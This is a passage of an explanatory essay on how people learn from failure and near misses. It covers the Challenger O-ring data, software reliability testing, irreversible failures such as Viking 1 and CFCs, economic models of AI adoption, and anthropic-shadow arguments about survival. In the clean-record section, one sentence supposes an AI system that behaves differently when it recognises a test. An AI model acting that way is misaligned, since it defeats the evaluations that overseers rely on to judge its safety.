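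*Learning from success and failure among skilled workers* (2016) proposes a similar process among doctors learning to open blocked arteries with stents. In its model, doctors who have failed several times choose easier cases. A good doctor with an unlucky start would then have fewer chances to discover that they could handle hard ones.

The hot stove effect supports Wildavsky and Hobart, who both think people give up on new things too readily. After the crash of 1882, London did without much electric light for over a decade, although the technology worked. Encouraging people to try again can correct this kind of mistake if they can afford another failure, but sharing results costs less. If the hundred companies had pooled their first results, they would have seen an average gain of 1 without any of them having to try again.

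### Near misses

A near miss is an event that luck or a last defence kept from becoming a disaster. Near misses do little harm and should be very instructive. *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010) reports that Desai, who co-wrote the rocket study, advises organisations to study small failures and near misses instead of waiting for major ones.

A near miss can look like a success. A chemical plant might have two safety barriers. In an emergency, the first fails 1% of the time if the plant is well run and 10% of the time if it is badly run. The second stops 90% of the accidents that get past the first, however well the plant is run. If the first barrier fails and the second holds, that is evidence that the plant is badly run, because this outcome is ten times as likely in a badly run plant (9%) as in a well-run one (0.9%). But if the manager records only that no accident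 happened, that outcome is slightly more likely in a well-run plant (99.9%) than in a badly run one (99%). Based on that record alone, the manager should become very slightly more confident in the plant, even though the first barrier's failure was a reason for alarm.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people do make this mistake. In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), people judged the manager of a space mission. They rated the manager about as highly when only luck had saved the mission from a serious problem as when nothing had gone wrong. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might damage it. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same figures for the risk. Dillon and Tinsley think near misses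 make a given risk feel smaller.

The hot stove effect may make people too cautious after a visible loss, while near misses may make them too bold. If dangers usually produce several near misses before the first disaster, people will tend to be boldest just before it.

### Challenger

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on the unusually cold morning of 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but they seal badly when they are cold.

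The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching because the forecast was for cold weather. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Part of the discussion was about O-ring damage on earlier flights. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), by Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, describes a graph that plotted the damage against temperature and left out every flight without damage. The people discussing it thought the undamaged flights showed nothing about the effect of temperature.

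NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and O-rings in these joints had suffered heat damage on seven of them:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

The link between temperature and damage is clear when the undamaged flights are included. All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with three of the other 19, or 16%. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 1 in 253. Temperature seems to matter much less when only the damaged flights are considered, because four were at lower temperatures and three at higher ones, including one at 75°F.

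The likelihood ratio shows why the undamaged flights mattered. To find out whether cold causes damage, we have to compare how often damage occurs in cold and in warm weather, and we can't calculate either rate without counting all the flights. The missing cases here were the successes, rather than the failures as in the business histories that Denrell criticised.

Dalal and his colleagues estimated that at 31°F, the temperature at the launch, the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13%. They estimated that waiting until it was 60°F would have cut that chance to about 2%. The 13% is uncertain because no shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F, so they had to extend the trend by 22 degrees. That uncertainty was itself a reason to wait, since earlier flights had not tested the joints in such cold.

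The earlier flights with damaged O-rings were also near misses. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA had taken comfort from an O-ring that burned only a third of the way through, calling this a safety factor of three. The designers had not meant the rings to burn at all. Feynman thought the damage showed that something was wrong, and that nobody understood it well enough to know that the burning would stop at a third next time.

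### What a clean record proves

Shuttles had flown 24 times before Challenger without a disaster. We can work out how much such a record shows. Suppose that each attempt fails with the same probability, p, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. To find the largest p that would still give a clean record one time in twenty, we solve

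(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is close to 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 such trials, the bound is 0.3%. A product with that failure rate and a million uses a day would fail 3,000 times a day.

For 24 shuttle flights, the bound is about 12%. According to Feynman, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers said about 1 in 100. The flight record was compatible with both figures, and even with a risk of 1 in 10. By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or 1.5%.

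The same bound applies to the history of technology. If none of the roughly 200 buildout booms in Gildea's list had caused a particular kind of disaster, the next boom could still have a 1.5% chance of causing it. This assumes that the booms are independent, that the next one is like the earlier ones, and that someone would have noticed and recorded the disaster. If any of these assumptions fails, the true rate may be well above the bound. For example, a thousand failure-free tests of an AI system provide little evidence about its ordinary use if it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

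### Why testing is not enough

A failure rate of 0.3% may be acceptable for a web page, but the controls of an airliner have to be far more reliable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for aircraft, that a critical system should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at one failure per billion hours, a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years would together have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

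Littlewood and Strigini show how little a period without failures establishes about a program's reliability. If someone starts with no idea how reliable a program is and then watches it run for t hours without failing, they should think it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To justify even odds on a billion hours without failure, testers would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

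Testing many copies of a system at once still takes too long to reveal very rare failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies would only reduce the average wait to 114 years.

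Engineers who fix each fault as it appears usually make a system more reliable, but the improvement slows over time because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the expected time between failures rose from 289 units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. This nearly fourfold improvement required total testing time to grow almost twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

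As testers removed six bugs from one program, its chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08%. Butler and Finelli calculated that if this trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for an airliner, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so after each repair engineers need another long run without failures to be as confident as they were before.

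Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can now easily simulate very long periods of use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought this had helped. But once a test is long enough, the main doubt is whether the simulation matches real use and would detect every failure. They also said that people had misread them as setting a fixed limit on how reliable anyone can show a system to be. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. For instance, a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something goes wrong. British guidelines in the early 1990s told engineers never to assume that its software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, testers could support that figure with 30,000 simulated emergencies, if these were realistic and the software handled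 every one correctly.

Regulators have approved aircraft without such proof. *Design for validation* quotes Brian Perry, an official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its specification. When software has contributed to accidents, the specification was wrong. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX had not accounted for a false reading from a single sensor, and two aircraft crashed.

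This record shows that people can build extremely reliable systems without being able to prove beforehand that they are reliable. They do it by keeping designs simple, changing little from one version to the next, checking the code line by line, and adding separate safeguards in case a component fails. These methods require engineers to understand how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody yet understands AI models well enough for this. That leaves mainly tests from the outside, which they say give very low confidence.

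Even for aircraft, most of the direct evidence of such low failure rates came after the planes entered service. Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers who achieved such a rate would not know it until the product had been through "a very great deal of operational use". Airlines could gather that evidence because, even after a terrible crash, there are still investigators to find the cause and other aircraft to fix.

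## When a failure can be undone

A failure is recoverable if the people affected can repair the damage and try again, as airlines can after a crash, and terminal if no further attempt is possible. Recovery can fail in four ways:

- The loss ends all further attempts.
- The damage destroys the means of repair.
- The damage spreads faster than anyone can repair it.
- People have come to depend on the technology so heavily that they cannot withdraw it.

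Only a loss that ends all further attempts is terminal by definition. After other losses, people may still recover, but later and with more difficulty.

### The price of a terminal failure

Suppose people try a new technology again and again. The first trial has a 10% chance of failing, and each trial teaches them enough to cut the chance by a tenth, to 9%, then 8.1%, and so on. The expected number of failures over all the trials, however many there are, is

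0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1

If people can recover from every failure, they should expect to fail about once, with no other harm, and in return the technology becomes almost perfectly safe. Many technologies would be worth one such failure.

If the first failure is terminal, what matters is the chance of never failing at all:

0.9 × 0.91 × 0.919 × … ≈ 0.36

So there is a 64% chance that people lose the technology and everything the later trials would have brought them, and a 49% chance that they lose it within the first ten trials. The terminal version is worse, but it looks safer if we count only failures, because nobody can fail a second time and the expected number of failures drops to 0.64.

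Faster learning can raise the chance of never failing, but not above 90%. If each trial cut the risk by a fifth instead of a tenth, the chance would rise to 60%. If people learned everything there was to know from the first trial, it would reach 90%, because they would still have to get through that trial before they could use its lessons. Only work done before the first trial can reduce its 10% risk of failure.

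The example also makes the optimistic assumption that the risk falls towards zero. If it levelled off at 1% per trial, the chance of getting through another hundred trials would be 37%, and people who kept going would eventually fail.

### Passenger airships

Whether a failure is final depends on who is trying to do what. A bankruptcy ends a company, but the investors can fund another one. Some failures end a whole technology's prospects, while society carries on without it.

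The German airship Hindenburg carried passengers across the Atlantic in 1936. On 6 May 1937 it caught fire while landing in New Jersey, and 36 people died. Most of the people on board survived, but the fire ended regular passenger travel by airship. Britain had already given up on airships after its R101 crashed in France in October 1930, killing 48 people. The government scrapped even the R100, a different design that had flown to Canada and back that summer.

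People can learn from a failure exactly what to change and still be unable to try again. The Hindenburg fire was widely seen, and engineers knew that the ship's hydrogen had burned and that helium would not have. But the United States controlled nearly all the world's helium and would not sell it to Nazi Germany.

Aeroplanes also crashed often in the 1930s, but there were thousands of them, from many makers, and a typical crash killed far fewer people. Losing one left plenty of others to improve. Only a handful of large airships existed, so the technology's reputation depended heavily on each one.

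Travellers lost little in the end, because Pan American began flying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939. Aeroplanes were becoming faster and cheaper, and would probably have replaced airships anyway. Society could absorb the loss because it had the kind of alternative that Wildavsky wanted it to keep. But enthusiasts for a technology have their own reason to be careful, since a spectacular early failure may end their chance to improve the technology.

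### An update that destroyed the means of updating

NASA's Viking 1 lander reached Mars in July 1976. Nobody could go there to repair it, but engineers could send its computer new instructions by radio. By 1982 three of its four batteries were losing capacity. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that engineers sent new instructions for charging them on 19 November, after which the lander never transmitted again.

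The engineers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. They soon realised that their new instructions had overwritten the settings for pointing the antenna at Earth. One of the lander's two radio receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through that antenna, so any correction would have to reach the lander through the same antenna.

The lander's operators had prepared for a loss of contact. In January 1982 they installed a program that would make the lander transmit on its own if it received nothing from Earth for about two months. But they had designed it to handle a broken receiver, and it relied on the same antenna settings as the normal channel, so one mistake disabled both.

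The rescue attempt lasted about four months. Engineers calculated where the antenna was probably pointing, sent commands at very high power, and tried to drive the antenna to the end of its range so they would know its position. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) that it would listen once more on 5 May, in case the automatic program worked after all. The lander never transmitted again. The settings the engineers had overwritten would have kept the antenna pointing at Earth until 1994.

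According to AMSAT, an organisation of amateur satellite radio operators, earlier software changes did not match the engineers' chart of the lander's memory. Before putting the new instructions into effect, the engineers confirmed that the lander had received them correctly, but this check could not show that the instructions were going to the wrong place.

Other spacecraft have been lost in the same way as Viking. *Phobos 1 lost* describes how a typing error in one line of code shut down the system that kept a Soviet Mars probe steady, so it could not point its antenna at Earth. Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure* traces the loss of an American orbiter in November 2006 to a mistake in an update sent that June. The staff had followed standard procedures, but these were not good enough to catch the mistake.

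Updating a spacecraft is still usually a good idea. Viking's engineers had sent many updates that worked, and without them the lander might have failed sooner. But a long record of successful repairs mostly shows that people can fix failures that leave the repair system working. It is much weaker evidence that they can fix a failure that affects the repair system itself.

### A gas that nobody could collect

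Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, developed them as refrigerants in the late 1920s to replace poisonous or flammable chemicals. In 1930 he demonstrated their safety by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. The demonstration was honest, because CFCs are stable and hardly react with anything at ground level. But their stability also lets them drift up unchanged to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

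The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the first warning in 1974. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later strengthened it. Under the strengthened treaty, rich countries ended almost all production by 1996, 22 years after the warning, and poorer countries did so by 2010, 36 years after it.

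Ending production did not remove the CFCs that had already spread through the atmosphere. One of the most common CFCs lasts about a hundred years on average, so around 60% of it would remain in the air after fifty years without new emissions. Scientists who assess the ozone layer for the United Nations estimated in 2022 that the ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

Damage can build up faster than it is repaired. Suppose the air contains 100 units of a gas, factories add 5 units a year, and natural processes remove 1% of the total each year. The total rises by 4 units in the first year. Even if governments cut emissions by half, the factories still add 2.5 units a year and the total keeps rising. It stops rising only if emissions fall by 80%. People who wait for clear harm before acting will see the harm get worse for some time after they act.

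Defenders of trial and error can reasonably claim CFCs as a success. Scientists found the problem and its cause, companies developed substitutes, and governments agreed on a remedy that is working. But they had time to do this only because the damage grew slowly, which was partly luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that manufacturers might have built the industry on bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, atom for atom. Crutzen thought the world would then have had a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for.

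### Collingridge's dilemma

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change or stop it, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the harmful effects often become clear only after people have put the technology into products and used it on a large scale. Such wide adoption also makes the harm hard to stop.

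Leaded petrol, another of Midgley's inventions, took almost a century to withdraw. He found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. At a government conference in May 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and others warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of experts investigated. After about seven months, the committee reported no good grounds for a ban, but said that longer exposure might still prove harmful and called for more research. Sales resumed, and the government did not follow up properly.

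Over the next fifty years, carmakers designed engines that needed high-octane fuel, and refiners relied on lead to supply it. American regulators began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s, but leaded petrol was sold for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in 2021. As the lead was removed, the average amount in Americans' blood fell quickly, by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. But removing it could not undo the harm to people who had already grown up with it.

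This history fits the second half of Collingridge's dilemma better than the first. In 1925, when leaded petrol would have been easy to withdraw, people already suspected it was harmful. They had no proof, though, and a seven-month study could not have proved the harm of a poison that takes years to act. Controlling a technology early may therefore require people to act on evidence that would not justify withdrawing something everybody uses.

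Collingridge advised people to make decisions they could later reverse or correct, and did not think that better prediction would solve the problem. He named several obstacles to reversing or correcting a decision, including competition between users of a technology, large scale, and long delays before the results appear.

A failure is easier to undo when alternatives are still available. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) notes that military needs steered early choices of nuclear reactor design, which later shaped the civilian industry. He suggests that governments fund less popular approaches to AI so that people have something to switch to if the main one turns out to be harmful. This funding would serve as insurance, even though most of the alternatives will never be needed.

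### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when people should develop land that nobody could later restore. In their two-period model, the benefit of developing the land is known for the first period but uncertain for the second. People learn the second-period benefit just before that period begins.

Suppose a company wants to build a dam in a valley. The dam would be worth 10 in the first decade. In the second decade it would be equally likely to bring a gain of 60 or a loss of 40, depending on what biologists learn about the valley in the meantime.

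| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 10 + (0.5 × 60) − (0.5 × 40) = 20 |
| Wait, then decide without new information | (0.5 × 60) − (0.5 × 40) = 10 |
| Wait, then decide after learning which it is | 0.5 × 60 = 30 |

Waiting is worth 30, because the company can see the news first and build only if it is good. Someone who forgot that the information was coming would value waiting at 10 and build now, which is worth 20. Arrow and Fisher called the difference between the two values of waiting, here 20, the quasi-option value of preserving the land.

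The case for waiting depends on the dam being permanent. If the company could remove it at no cost after bad news, building now would be worth 10 + 30 = 40, and waiting would only lose the first decade's benefit. Permanence does not always justify waiting, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never claimed it did. If the dam were worth 25 in the first decade, building now would be worth 35, more than waiting. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* also points out that delay gains nothing if no further information can settle the question.

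Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information arrives whether or not anyone builds. In 1984 A. Myrick Freeman, and separately Jon Miller and Frank Lad, considered the case where people can get the information only by developing some of the land. In that case it is best to develop at least a little. If building on 1% of the valley revealed everything, the small trial would be worth 0.1 in the first decade plus 30 from good news, minus 0.2 if the news was bad and the company was stuck with what it had built. The total is 29.9, almost as much as waiting for free information would be worth.

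Fisher and Hanemann accepted the logic but doubted that it often applied. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without clearing the forest. Where development does provide the information, they thought the right policy depends on how much development is needed to get it. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, give the example of felling a few trees, which shows little about whether a species will die out. People learn more by felling more of the forest, but doing so may cause the extinction.

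### Slow adoption or fast

Two recent models apply these ideas to AI and seem to reach opposite conclusions. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), a new technology can spread to every sector of the economy and makes output grow faster. It may also turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors using it cannot go back to the old technology.

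In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger just by waiting. In one example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is to start using the technology in the sectors where harm would be smallest and add others as confidence grows. If half of the sectors cannot switch back and damage is one to five times what a sector produces, every sector should be using the technology after about 40 years.

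It can be better to adopt a more promising technology more slowly. When Acemoglu and Lensman raise the technology's growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years instead of 40. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. It also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too soon, because other people would bear part of the harm.

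Joshua Gans changes the assumption about learning. In his model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely, so they learn nothing during a pause. He concludes that if they can stop using the technology once they find that it is harmful, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt it faster.

We can compare the two assumptions within Gans's two-period setup. Suppose that using a technology everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period, and that there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 3 per period. In the row for learning with time, research is certain to reveal any harm by the end of the first period. In the row for learning through use, the chance of discovering harm equals the share of the economy using the technology. The table shows the best first-period choice and its expected value over both periods, without discounting:

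| How people learn of harm | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt everywhere (0.80) | Adopt in about 58% of the economy (0.30) |
| With time, whatever they do | Adopt everywhere (0.80) | Wait (0.70) |

In this example, people who can reverse their choice should adopt the technology immediately under both assumptions. If the chance of harm were 35%, the technology would lose 0.05 on average in the first period. People who could learn by waiting should then wait, but those who could learn only through use should still adopt it everywhere if they could stop later, because a 65% chance of a benefit in the second period outweighs that loss.

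When people cannot reverse their choice, how they learn makes a large difference. But even if they can learn only by using a technology, they should hold back in part of the economy, because they will be stuck in the second period with whatever they adopt in the first. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversible harm is a reason for caution. They disagree about whether time and research can reveal the harms of AI without wide use.

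Gans's argument is good where harm depends on how people behave. A laboratory testing a social media algorithm might find no immediate harm, but miss what happens once millions of people have changed their habits. He accepts that laboratories do better where a product works the same way in use as in testing, and that drug regulators already rely on this. Acemoglu and Lensman think that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also concede that early use might teach people about harms, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

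Gans (2024) and Acemoglu and Lensman differ less on policy than in their models, since all three would allow limited use before full use. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans expects some effects of AI to be hard to reverse and calls for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the danger looks small.

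The value of limited use depends on how much a small trial reveals. In Freeman's version of the valley, building on 1% of the land reveals everything. In Gans's model, using a technology in 1% of the economy has only a 1% chance of revealing the harm, so a small trial is safe but provides very little information. Neither assumption can be right for every harm. A small trial would quickly show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it might never show what happens when most companies in a market rely on the same chatbot.

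None of these models includes a terminal failure. The dam company still exists after the bad news, and Acemoglu and Lensman treat a disaster as a continuing loss, with people still making decisions after it happens. In Gans's model, discovering harm is useful because people can then stop. If the first sign of a harm is a failure that nobody survives, discovering it that way is useless. People would have to learn about it from research, or from smaller failures with the same cause.

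## What survival so far says about fatal failures

No technology has yet killed everyone, and many people take comfort from that. They add that earlier generations expected disaster from technologies we now use without worry.

### Warnings that turned out to be wrong

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm a16z, writes in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He recommends the Pessimists Archive, which collects old examples. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, he adds that a moral panic may start from a legitimate concern but inflates it into hysteria.

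Later that month the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, used similar examples in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists him among the speakers who denied that AI research poses an existential threat. He said that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought passengers would be unable to breathe on a train at 50 km/h.

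Writing, printing and trains are on the list of past panics because they turned out to be safe, so the list doesn't show that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technology, or that they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI. Nobody cites the warnings against filling passenger airships with hydrogen as a panic, because they were right. The same is true of Yandell Henderson's 1925 warning about leaded petrol and Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning about CFCs. Warnings are selected by how they turned out, much as technology booms are. A list of only the warnings that came true would be equally poor evidence that AI is dangerous.

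Andreessen accepts that many new technologies have had bad results, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. If he is right that every important technology causes a panic, then a panic is no evidence of whether a technology is dangerous. If 5 of 100 new technologies are very dangerous and people panic about all 100, 95% of the panics are mistaken, but a technology that people panic about has a 5% chance of being very dangerous, the same as before anyone panicked.

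Some of the mocked warnings were also partly right. The blogger algon33 points out that machines did put textile workers out of work and writing did make people worse at memorising. He thinks these changes were worth it, but adds that he is judging by modern values and that the people who gave the warnings might disagree.

Defenders of the argument can reply that many technologies on the safe list were dangerous at first. Engines set vehicles on fire many times before engineers learned to add firewalls and fire suppression systems. There are far more bad ways to build an engine than good ones, and people found the good ones by trial and error. On this view, the list shows that people are good at making dangerous things safe.

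The argument that people learn from technological failures works well for engines. Even if an engine fire burned down a city, engineers elsewhere could still work out what went wrong. But the argument assumes that every failure is recoverable, which people who fear a terminal failure from AI dispute. A list of past technologies cannot settle the matter by itself, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to make the list.

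### The anthropic shadow

Observer selection is a selection effect in which some outcomes cannot appear in any record because they would leave nobody to keep one. The blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses it to answer people who say that prophets of doom have always been wrong. If a prophet had been right that the world would end, nobody would be left to notice.

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom tried to measure this effect, building on a model from Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let P be the probability that a catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption, happened during some past period, and let Q be the probability that humanity would survive it.

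Take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like ours. The catastrophe strikes 500 of them and spares the inhabitants of 50. The other 500 planets have no catastrophe, so 550 planets still have people on them, and only 50 of those, or about 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. In general,

P(catastrophe happened, given that we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true probability of 50% is 5.5 times the 9% that the survivors find in their records. The gap grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If Q is zero, nobody survives the catastrophe, so no inhabited planet has one in its records, however often it strikes. Ćirković and his co-authors call the hidden part of history the anthropic shadow. They conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of how likely an event is if that event would certainly have killed everyone.

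Ćirković and colleagues apply this to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth or even make the surrounding universe uninhabitable. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for about 4.5 billion years, and the Earth and Moon were still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed any other outcome.

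They think some of these risks can still be estimated, because some evidence comes from outside the Earth's own history. Astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, for instance. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the Earth's rather late formation to estimate the risk of the most extreme collider disaster. If such disasters often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom put the rate at less than one in a billion per year.

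### Survival is evidence too

Across the 1,000 planets, survivors' records contain too few catastrophes on average. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that survivors should not raise their estimate of the risk to correct for this. Survival is itself evidence that the risk is low, and he shows that this evidence cancels out the bias in the records.

The people of an imaginary planet have lived through eleven eras and find traces of exactly one giant eruption. They know that each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each era is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

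| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all eleven eras | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that they survived | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. If we take survival for granted, a single eruption points to the higher risk, because survivors on a dangerous planet will usually have had unusually few eruptions. But survival was very unlikely on the dangerous planet, and this far outweighs the first effect. All the evidence together favours 1 in 11, the frequency in the planet's own records, by 72 to 1. Counting eruptions and ignoring who survived gives the same ratio.

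According to Thomas, the figure of 5.5 applies when we already know the true risk. If we knew it was 50%, we should expect survivors to find the catastrophe in only 9% of past periods. But we want to infer the risk from the records, and Thomas thinks they are a reliable guide if they are long enough.

Comparisons with ordinary survivorship bias can therefore mislead. In one of Thomas's examples, a researcher finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence for the diet, because the researcher selected people who had already lived to 100. If he had picked ten young people at random and all ten had reached 100, it would be strong evidence for the diet.

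We could not have found ourselves on a dead planet, even though we did not choose the Earth from a list of surviving ones. To test whether this matters, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She could have found it lifeless, so she can clearly treat its long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. Thomas argues that Jack should draw the same conclusion, since the only extra thing he knows is that he is Jack.

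In *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), Toby Crisford uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence about risk. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive, then have to play again with either gun. Players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while players who switch have about a 0.1% chance, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. Someone who thinks survival is no evidence would have no reason to prefer keeping the same gun.

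### Reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to use your own existence as evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random pick from all observers in whichever universe is real. Under the self-indication assumption, you also give more weight to possible universes that contain more observers. The two assumptions often lead to different conclusions, so we might expect the anthropic shadow to exist under one of them.

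In simple cases, the anthropic shadow exists under neither assumption. Suppose the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the two were equally likely beforehand. The chance of survival was then either 1% or 90%. If the total number of people who ever live is the same in every history where humanity survives, then under both assumptions, survival is evidence for the lower risk by 90 to 1, whereas someone who believes in the anthropic shadow would stay at even odds.

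Crisford found that the anthropic shadow still holds under two extra assumptions. The first, which may well be true, is that the universe contains so many inhabited planets that somebody will reach our stage of history however high the risk is. The second is that we should compare ourselves only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Under these assumptions, our being alive at this stage is no evidence about the risk, and the only evidence left is the misleading records.

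Crisford finds the second assumption arbitrary, and it is hard to say what "the same stage" would mean for an alien civilisation. He adds that Bostrom himself has argued against trusting conclusions that change with the group of observers we compare ourselves with. Thomas admits that his own case also depends on a disputed choice about when people should match their beliefs to known probabilities. But the critics have the better argument, because Thomas's choice is the one we already make when we estimate a coin's bias by flipping it, whereas the shadow requires a special rule for our own survival.

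Humanity's survival can still count as evidence. That doesn't make Andreessen's list of false alarms good evidence, because people picked those examples for turning out well. Humanity's history includes every danger it has faced, whether or not anyone warned about it.

### The natural risk of extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's survival to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has thought of. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of lasting t years is

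e^(−μt)

Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given a 10% chance of lasting that long. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

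The three researchers worried about observer selection because early humans may have needed a long time to develop science. They found that it usually changes their limits by less than a factor of two. Suppose that a species typically goes extinct after 1,000 years but needs a million years to develop science. The rare species that develops science before going extinct will have done so unusually fast, so its scientists will look back on about 1,000 years of history, not the 200,000 years that humans have survived.

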